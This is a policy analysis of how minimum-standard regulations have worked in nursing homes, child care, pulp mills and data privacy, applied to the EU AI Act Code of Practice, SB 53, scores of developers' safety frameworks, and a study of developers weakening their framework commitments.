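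*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) found a similar pattern in two larger states, California and Ohio, which had tightened existing minimums. Total nursing hours rose by 5 percent on average. According to Bowblis and Ghattas, the quarter of homes with the lowest staffing added registered nurses and aides, while the quarter with the highest staffing cut aides.

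It isn't clear why well-staffed nursing homes would cut back. In New Mexico and Vermont, they relied less on nurses hired through outside contractors, who are probably the easiest to let go. Some owners may have taken the official minimum to mean that they had more nurses than they needed. Poorly staffed homes, which were suddenly hiring, may also have competed for the same nurses. The same could happen in AI. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a law that sends every developer looking for them could draw some away from the best teams.

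### More hours from cheaper staff

The minimums in these states set hours of staffing but did little to specify who worked them. In New Mexico, low-staffed homes raised their total hours while slightly reducing those of registered nurses. In Vermont, they hired more licensed nurses but added so many aides that licensed nurses' share of staff didn't rise. Chen and Grabowski likewise found that homes shifted towards less qualified staff and cut jobs outside direct care, which the minimums didn't cover.

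Researchers disagree about how much residents gained. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe failings and improvements in some conditions that need intensive nursing. The economist Jordan Matsudaira, who also studied California, found that nearly three quarters of homes were below the new standard. Those homes added staff, but he found no effect on other measures of quality. In New Mexico and Vermont, pressure ulcers and physical restraints did not become less common at low-staffed homes. At well-staffed homes, restraints and stiffened joints became less common even though staff hours fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more hours mean better care.

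Lin (2010), in *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, reports the largest benefit. In national data for 1996 to 2005, raising the minimum licensed-nurse time in nursing homes by half an hour per resident per day improved the quality of care by 25 percent, mainly because low-quality homes got better. This minimum may have worked better than most rules on total staffing hours because homes can't meet it by hiring aides.

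The Code's 20 business days for most model tests are like a count of hours, in that a developer could fill them with inexperienced testers. The requirement for state-of-the-art testing is meant to prevent this, but an inspector can check the number of days far more easily than the testers' skill.

California raised its minimum for nursing home staffing again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day, and required aides to provide 2.4 of those hours. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared the state with neighbouring states that had not changed their rules. The rule raised total staffing by 4.8 percent, but in 2019 only about 90 percent of homes met the overall minimum and about 70 percent met the minimum for aides. Three of 13 quality measures showed statistically significant improvement at the 10 percent level or better, though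 chance alone would produce about one such result.

Florida, by contrast, lowered its minimum for aides from 2.5 hours to 2 in 2022. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) found that average nursing care fell from 3.93 hours in April 2021 to 3.60 in October 2022, while hospital admissions and emergency visits increased. This suggests that the old minimum had kept staffing higher. The evidence is weak, though, because the study compares one state before and after the change, and those 18 months were during the pandemic.

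Rachel Werner and colleagues found that staffing minimums increased staffing in nursing homes without causing closures, which owners often warn stricter minimums will do. Their study covered nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023, and half of those states had no minimum. The minimums added about $273,000 a year in labour costs, but net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, where Werner is executive director, summarised the results in 2026.

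Werner could not fully explain the extra revenue. Homes may have attracted more patients covered by Medicare, which pays better, or states may have raised what they pay for poorer residents. If states paid more, taxpayers helped cover the cost of the rule, and AI developers can't count on similar help. LeadingAge, a trade association for aged-care providers, points out that the researchers did not check whether homes had saved money elsewhere, such as on housekeeping.

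### Child care centres that closed

*The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) followed individual child care centres and local markets in the United States as states changed their rules. Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones.

A likely reason is that parents in richer areas could pay more for better care, whereas centres in poorer areas could neither raise fees nor absorb the cost. Families who lost a place may have turned to relatives or informal carers, whom the rules often don't cover. If so, the average quality of the remaining centres overstates the benefit to children. The same could happen if an AI developer left a regulated market and its customers switched to a model they could download and run without supervision.

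Hotz and Xiao compared each place with itself over time, so lasting differences between states can't explain the results. But a state may tighten its rules when something else is also changing, such as parents' incomes or public spending on child care. Their comparison of richer and poorer areas also doesn't show whether the best centres improved, because both kinds of area have good and bad centres.

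### Pulp mills that went beyond the law

The nursing home studies measure hours that a regulator has fixed. Pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, are a well-documented case of how firms can also do far more than a law requires. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) examined 14 mills in British Columbia, New Zealand, Australia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers at every mill, along with many regulators and environmental activists, and collected data on three kinds of water pollution: organic waste that uses up oxygen, solid particles, and chlorine compounds linked to dioxins.

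Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 mills cut their organic waste per ton of pulp by 91 percent, solid particles by 50 percent and chlorine compounds by 83 percent, and the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest mills narrowed considerably. All 14 mills in the study generally complied with their permits, and usually discharged much less organic waste and particles than the law allowed. Kagan and colleagues had long records for two mills, one among the best and one among the worst, and both followed the industry's trend. The industry's minimum performance therefore rose a great deal, and its best practice also improved.

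Large differences between mills remained, however. The three cleanest mills on each measure discharged 23 percent as much organic waste as the three dirtiest, 34 percent as much solid matter and 36 percent as much of the chlorine compounds (leaving out one extreme mill for the last figure). Two of the three mills with the least organic waste were among the three worst for chlorine compounds, and only one mill was in the top three on all three measures. AI developers may be just as uneven across different risks.

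No country's or state's mills were consistently cleaner than the others', even though US regulators wrote more detailed rules and imposed penalties more often. Managers at one company with mills in both the US and Canada contrasted an American "enforcement frenzy" with Canadian officials who worked with them on a schedule. Kagan and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between mills to pressure from local communities and activists and to managers' attitudes. In a related article, *Social License and Environmental Protection*, the same researchers call this outside pressure a "social license", meaning society's expectations of a company, whether or not they are written into law. Cost still limited how far beyond the law a mill would go.

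The researchers classified each mill's management before they analysed its pollution data, which makes the evidence on managers more credible. The sample of mills is weaker. They chose three mills for their excellent reputations and two for average or poor ones, had figures on chlorine compounds for only nine, and included no unregulated mills. Laws, technology and public opinion all changed over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the 91 percent reduction the law caused. Kagan and colleagues conclude that regulation mattered greatly, but mainly in combination with these other pressures.

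People who live near a pulp mill can often smell it and see its effect on the river. People can't observe the risks from an AI laboratory this way, so outside pressure on developers depends much more on what they publish. SB 53, California's law, is less demanding than the Code but requires developers to publish more. If the best AI developers respond to public pressure as the cleanest mills did, SB 53 could improve best practice more than its modest requirements suggest.

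### Rules that reached beyond their region

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. Websites often send visitors' data to outside companies that provide advertising or count visits. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked connections to such companies on more than 110,000 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites cut these connections substantially, including websites that the law did not bind. The cuts were largest among less popular sites and where personal data was involved.

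This is good evidence that a regional rule can change conduct elsewhere, but a website with fewer connections isn't necessarily careful with the data it still shares. The change may also have been short-lived. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 sites and found that their use of outside technology companies for EU visitors fell by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the drop for advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely, lasted.

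GDPR also changed who stayed in business. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have treated data badly, and their departure would have raised the minimum standard, but others may have been harmless products whose makers couldn't afford a lawyer. Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost less business than other suppliers of web technology and gained market share.

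Privacy policies are written promises, like safety frameworks, and the GDPR had mixed effects on them. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared 6,278 policies from inside and outside the EU with their earlier versions. The policies grew longer and covered more of what the law requires, and those of EU websites changed most. Many still lacked several required elements, and some covered additional topics only in vague terms. Those vague additions would still count as improvements if policies were judged only by the number of topics they covered. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) found that many US online services treated European and American users differently. A company can write separate terms for each region at little cost, so promises may spread to other regions less readily than changes to a website's code.

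Car emissions limits show how one government's rule can spread when others adopt it. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named this pattern the "California effect". US law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones and lets other states adopt California's limits. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and allowed California to go further. A few years later, twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits. Carmakers already had to build cleaner cars for California, so the same limits elsewhere hurt them less.

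The minimum standard rose outside California because other governments changed their laws, so this case is weak evidence of what carmakers would have done by choice. Vogel's account is also a history of legislation and doesn't measure how each carmaker responded. California's vehicle rules also depend on federal approval, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions withdrawing it for several of the newer ones.

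### Why AI may turn out differently

Bowblis and Ghattas could not tell from a sample of 114 nursing homes whether the new rules had affected closures. The AI Act's effects are likely to be harder to detect, because its strictest duties for models may apply to no more than 15 companies. In a group that small, a merger or a new chief executive at one company can change the average as much as a law does. Most leading developers are also subject to both the AI Act and SB 53, which leaves no good comparison group.

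AI safety is also harder to measure than hours of care or tons of waste. Researchers could count both staff and pressure ulcers in nursing homes, but they still disagreed about whether more staff made residents healthier. Most assessments of AI developers rely on documents, and two careful readers may score the same document differently.

AI also changes quickly. Two and a half hours of care meant much the same in 2004 as in 2000, and pulp mills had decades to improve a basic process that stayed recognisable. But a test that could detect the dangerous abilities of last year's AI model may miss those of this year's, so a developer that keeps its practices constant may be getting worse at managing risk.

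Finally, the worst harms from AI may be rare and very large. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year and a law halved it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 90 percent to 95 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, and so would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Researchers will have to judge the law by tests, security measures and reported incidents, without knowing exactly how these relate to the danger.

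Large harms also make partial compliance less valuable. When 90 percent of California's nursing homes met the minimum, it protected the residents of those homes regardless of what the other homes did. If nine out of ten AI developers met a safety standard but the tenth had the most dangerous model, most of the risk could remain, and it would fall on everyone.

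## What the Code asks compared with what developers had already promised

A minimum standard forces change only at companies that fall short of it. When the Code came out in July 2025, some of its requirements were lower than what the leading developers had already promised, many were about the same, and a few went beyond anything a developer had put in writing.

### Most requirements had a precedent

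*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with documents that more than a dozen companies had already published, including safety frameworks and model cards (the reports that developers publish about individual models). For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

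The comparison makes it hard to argue that the drafters invented most of the measures, but it doesn't show that companies already met them. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall far short of it. The researchers warned against reading their comparison as a test of legal compliance.

The drafters reduced the chapter's commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final version. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, accepted that they had streamlined the safety measures but still called the Code overly prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

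Most of the final text had precedents too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for nine elements in the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Each element has a counterpart in the final Code.

| Element | Where the Code covers it | Frameworks with the element, out of 12 |
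|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | Measure 5.1 | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | Commitment 8 | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | Measure 1.3 | 12 |
| Protection of model parameters from theft | Commitment 6 | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | Measure 4.1 | 9 |
| Timing of tests | Measure 1.2 | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | Measure 4.2 | 9 |
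| Conditions for halting development | Measure 4.2 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Appendix 3.2 | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements in their frameworks. Meta refused to sign the Code, although its own framework already included the Code's main safety elements, at least in outline. Cohere, a Canadian developer that did sign, had only four of the nine.

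### What the leaders had already promised

METR counted vague promises the same as firm ones. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 percent on one it partly addresses, and 75 percent on one it covers well with minor gaps. "We may" scores lower than "we will". The criteria overlap with the Code's measures, although the researchers didn't design them to test compliance.

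The twelve companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, which the Code covers in Measure 4.2. Ten scored at least 50 percent, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 scored 75 percent. Several leading companies also had tiers of dangerous capability, as Measure 4.1 requires. The Code also requires these tiers to be measurable, but most companies defined theirs with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help counts as meaningful.

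In some areas, at least one company had promised more than the Code requires:

- **Publication.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent for promising to keep the public informed about their risk assessments. The Code requires public summaries only in some cases.
- **Outside audits.** G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework, and Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year. The Code leaves external checks of this kind to what is "appropriate".
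- **Security.** G42 aimed to keep even state-sponsored attackers away from its most sensitive models. The Code requires this only of signatories that expect states to attack.
- **Unreleased models.** OpenAI promised safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not it plans a release. The AI Act covers only models that reach the EU market. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this a crucial gap in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), because a company could lose control of a model that it uses only for its own research.

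The Code gives these companies no reason to do better in these areas. They could promise less and still comply, although SB 53 would require the large developers among them to keep publishing a framework.

### What only some had promised

The Code presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if it has certain arrangements, including a board committee that oversees risk management, an executive outside research and product development who monitors it, and someone, such as a head of internal audit, who checks that it works. Companies had documented different parts of this. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse management's decisions. Microsoft mentioned independent internal audit, but seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, did not mention internal audit of AI risk.

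Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. But the officer also decides with the chief executive whether a model may go ahead, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role is meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic may therefore have needed to clarify the role to benefit from the Code's presumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with company frameworks, lists no oversight body for xAI and only an unspecified "leadership team" for Meta. It lists no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

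Security promises varied even more. Amazon scored 74 percent for nearly three pages of detail, including encryption with 256-bit keys, as the Code specifies. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Because xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, it must now give the AI Office a full description of its security measures.

xAI did better than most developers at describing how harm could come about, which the Code calls risk modelling. It set out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Only xAI and Meta published concrete scenarios of this kind, while the Code requires scenarios for every systemic risk a signatory identifies.

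Companies also differed in how thoroughly they promised to test their models' abilities. OpenAI scored 90 percent for describing several ways to draw out those abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent. Five companies scored zero because they showed no awareness that testers should match what a real attacker could do.

### What nobody had promised

In July 2025, according to Papadatos, no company's framework fully addressed all four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider. Anthropic's framework left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework covered all four by the end of September.

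No developer had promised to estimate how likely and how severe each scenario would be. Companies usually tested what a model could do and compared the result with a threshold, which doesn't show how likely the harm is. The Code requires these estimates, but an estimate can be a single word, so a company could comply without learning much.

The twelve companies also did poorly at looking for risks they had not anticipated. Nine scored zero and three scored 10 percent. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This had a precedent in an early version of OpenAI's framework, which described a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, but OpenAI later dropped it.

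Outside testing is a bigger change. Anthropic and OpenAI had mentioned outside evaluators but kept the right to decide when to use them, whereas the Code usually requires them. The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one. None of the twelve companies had promised to let evaluators report their findings without interference. Under the Code, signatories may not retaliate against these post-release evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

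Developers may already do work that they haven't promised to do. OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5 extensively before its release in August 2025, although its framework did not require this. For OpenAI, the Code may mainly make an existing practice mandatory. A company that had never used outside testers needs new contracts, new staff and more time before each release.

### How far apart the frameworks were

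Overall scores in the SaferAI study ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues chose deliberately demanding criteria, so a low score doesn't mean that a company was breaking the law. They grouped the criteria into four areas with equal weight:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and scenarios of how harm could happen.
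- **Risk analysis** covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether a model exceeds that level.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who checks and what the public learns.

The researchers also calculated the score a company would get by adopting the best provision that any company had on each criterion. They call this the "peer ceiling", but this report calls it the "composite best score" because no company has reached it. Part of their governance data shows how it works.

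| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Microsoft | Best of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Management risk committee | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| External audit | 75 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Simple average | 44 | 13 | 58 | 21 | 76 |

The composite averages 76 on these four criteria, although no company averages more than 58. Across all 65 criteria, with more weight given to those the researchers consider more important, the composite scores 54 percent.

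| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Composite best score | Composite minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 7 | 20 | 49 | 75 | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 5 | 21 | 41 | 54 | 33 |
| Risk identification | 7 | 16 | 32 | 47 | 31 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 17 | 28 | 39 | 22 |
| Overall | 8 | 18 | 34 | 54 | 36 |

The gap is largest in governance because good arrangements exist but few companies have adopted more than one or two of them. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees, risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies can copy these arrangements. There is much less to copy in risk analysis. For instance, no company scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance may be weak because companies haven't adopted existing practices,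 and risk analysis because good practices still need to be developed. If they are right, a legal minimum could improve governance quickly, but better risk analysis would first require more research.

The composite probably overstates what one company could achieve. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company with a less capable model can promise a great deal if it doesn't expect to act on the promise soon. Taking the highest of twelve scores also favours any score that happened to be generous. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 has two of the four best scores in the governance example.

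### Lifting the lowest scores or the highest

Two kinds of improvement would look different in the overall scores. In the first, a law would raise every company below 18 percent to exactly 18 percent and change nothing else. In the second, Anthropic alone would adopt the best provision on every criterion.

| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 8 | 19.1 | 34 |
| Every score below 18 rises to 18 | 18 | 21.5 | 34 |
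| Only Anthropic adopts the best provisions | 8 | 20.8 | 54 |
| All twelve adopt the best provisions | 54 | 54 | 54 |

Five modest improvements among the lowest scores raise the average more than a 20-point increase in the highest score. The figure of 18 is only illustrative because the researchers didn't score the Code. If signatories had to match the best provision in every area, even the company with the highest score would have a lot to do.

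The true floor was also lower than 8 percent, because six other companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). If each counts as zero, the average for all eighteen companies is 12.7 percent, and raising every lower score to 18 percent lifts it to 20.3 percent. Mistral has since signed the Code, which obliges it to write a framework for any systemic-risk model. The Code may therefore have its largest effect on written promises at companies that had published none.

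Such companies can now improve their written frameworks with little effort. METR (2025) has released a model framework, based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter, that anyone may copy for free. A developer could fill in the blanks and get a much better score without running any extra tests.

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of companies' frameworks, not what the companies did. The two can differ, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed to sharing test results. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model.

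The study's scores do not cleanly reflect practice before regulation, because it used Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework, which the companies had rewritten after the Code came out. The study also does not cover Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind.

### Requirements that can rise over time

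The Code's drafters used a "state of the art" standard because a fixed list of duties would do little to improve best practice once the leading companies had complied with it. The standard covers model tests, risk modelling, risk estimates, the safety framework as a whole and the way a company checks its safeguards. A signatory may have to update its report on a model already on the market if a much better test appears.

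The Code also recognises a more efficient approach as an advance that others should consider, if a developer can show that it is at least as safe. This gives leading developers a reason to look for precautions that cost less, which weaker developers would also find easier to adopt.

Neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies who decides what the state of the art is, or when a new method becomes part of it. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' own practice is not enough to define it. They say a university laboratory or an independent tester could also advance the state of the art, so the legal minimum could exceed what any developer currently does.

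The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises a proposal that sets three tests for a new method. It must be technically feasible for developers to use, its benefit must justify its burden, and outsiders must be able to check the claims made for it. Anyone could send evidence to the AI Office, which would assess it, with help from the EU's scientific panel where necessary. The Office would also keep a register of methods that qualify, and only some readers could see sensitive details.

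The third test gives developers another reason to keep a costly precaution secret, because a method that outsiders can't check doesn't become part of the legal minimum. The proposal allows partial disclosure and secure ways to submit evidence, but these would help only with developers that want to share what they do.

Experts would also have to agree on what works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the speed of technical change. Where experts disagree, a signatory can defend a wide range of methods as state of the art. This is most likely in risk analysis, where even the best frameworks scored poorly. The signatories are still working out some basic points. They spent part of a taskforce meeting on how a company should forecast its models' future abilities and identify scenarios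 of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The standard for safeguards is looser than the one for tests. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", and the best practice that developers currently accept can be enough. The Code's preamble says that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, but a developer could still argue that a particular measure need not be. If the leading developers all relaxed their safeguards, the accepted best practice could become weaker too.

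This is a realistic concern because some companies already judge their own risks against their competitors'. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and to press the US government for regulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models. A developer with such a clause can weaken its safeguards without breaking its promise. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting on the state of the art, which doesn't depend on what developers accept.

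### Requirements that could hold practice still

Other parts of the Code give companies a fixed target. A signatory that adopts the listed governance arrangements, where they suit the risks of its models, benefits from the presumption and has no legal reason to try anything better. Adopting them would still be a large improvement for most developers, because they had documented few of them. But once every company has a risk committee and an independent risk executive, the Code does little to encourage a stronger arrangement, such as an outside body with the power to stop a release.

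The security appendix names specific tools, including multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored models and software that detects intruders. Such lists go out of date, and a busy company may do only what is listed. That would not meet its legal duty, because its measures must also be good enough to stop the attackers it has said it will defend against. As models become more valuable to steal, that duty should become harder to meet even if the list never changes.

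A third risk comes from a rule that lets developers skip outside evaluation and publish less if they show that a new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Earlier practice therefore becomes an accepted baseline for some later models. The exemption should matter little at the frontier, because it excludes models that score meaningfully higher than the reference on tests of general or dangerous abilities. It is more useful to developers some way behind the frontier, so it could leave the minimum standard lower than the rest of the Code suggests.

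Critics disagree about whether the Code is too specific or too vague. De Champris thought it prescribed too much, whereas *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says it gives too little guidance on turning its risk tiers and thresholds into a working system. Both criticisms have some basis, since the Code is far more detailed about paperwork and security than about acceptable risk.

The experts who drafted the chapter expected parts of it to become outdated. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the final text, they urged the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews, since a model at the frontier when the Code came out would be well behind two years later.

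## How published frameworks changed as the rules arrived

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic published five new versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so a score for one version can soon be based on promises the company no longer makes. Comparing successive versions shows which promises companies kept, added or dropped as the EU and California rules approached.

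### Tracing 710 commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time.

A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the corresponding passage in the newer version. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what a test result would lead to. Rewording alone did not count. This produced 710 cases, including new commitments.

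Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Companies also added 173 commitments. When these additions are included, the 230 changes make up 48 percent of all material changes.

| Newer version | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
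|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| xAI second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
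| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The table counts all commitments equally, even a promise to stop training a dangerous model and a promise to hold a meeting, so it can't show whether a framework became better or worse overall. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect but stronger in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the share of weakenings is 70 percent.

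Companies did not tell readers about many of these changes. Eight of the twelve newer versions came with some account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A reader of those accounts alone could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes (64 percent) by Zhu's strict measure, which requires the company to say what happened to the commitment. The figure is 30 percent under a lenient measure that also gives credit for naming only the general topic.

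On the strict measure, changelogs failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, too close to tell apart. Companies seem to have mentioned the topics of both kinds of change about equally often but explained the weakening changes less often. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in new measures.

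An agent based on Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 cases. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. All the later reliability checks also used Claude models, and no other person coded the documents independently. On a sample of fifty cases, the coding by two other Claude models almost always matched Zhu's on whether and how a commitment had changed. Agreement was much lower on whether the company had announced the change, with a score below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure for unidentified changes fell from 53 percent to 30, while the share of weakenings fell only from 77 percent to 75. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore firmer than the finding about how often changes went unannounced. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic is one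 of the companies in the study.

### Before and after January 2026

In the six framework revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 113 of the 144 material changes to existing commitments (78 percent) weakened them. In the six revisions afterwards, 117 of 162 did (72 percent). Between the two periods, the share of unidentified changes rose from 60 to 67 percent on the strict measure.

Neither shift is evidence of the law's effect. OpenAI appears only in the group before the date, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the group after it. Among the three companies in both groups, the share of weakenings rose from 82 to 93 percent at Anthropic and from 59 to 71 percent at xAI, but fell from 74 to 38 percent at Google DeepMind.

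The date is also a poor dividing line because companies could prepare for both sets of rules months earlier. If the line is instead July 2025, when the Code was published, Zhu's counts give 87 percent before and 70 percent after. This larger apparent improvement relies on an earlier group that consists almost entirely of one revision by Anthropic and one by OpenAI.

### What the law requires of a revision

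Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term. The Code requires signatories to assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update they send to the AI Office must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

The Code's requirements limit how far a signatory can weaken its framework. But under SB 53, a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out.

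Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, so a general explanation may be enough. Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would satisfy this duty. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its smaller revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written notes did not identify two of them. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter, but the AI Office has the staff to do this and receives every signatory's updates.

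The clearest example in Zhu's data of a company lowering a commitment to a legal minimum involves a minor promise by Microsoft. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the same interval as in the Code, and its changelog gave the reason as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

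### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted mainly of conditional promises when it first appeared in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause training or delay release if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic loosened these terms in October 2024, when version 2.0 let the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim safeguards. But version 2.2, from May 2025, still contained a promise to pause training in some cases until security was good enough.

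Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026 and removed Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, and the most demanding ones are now recommendations. Zhu counted 56 weakenings, 4 strengthenings and 26 additions. Some of the removed commitments were unrelated to pausing. For example, Anthropic no longer promises to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards, a change its announcement did not mention.

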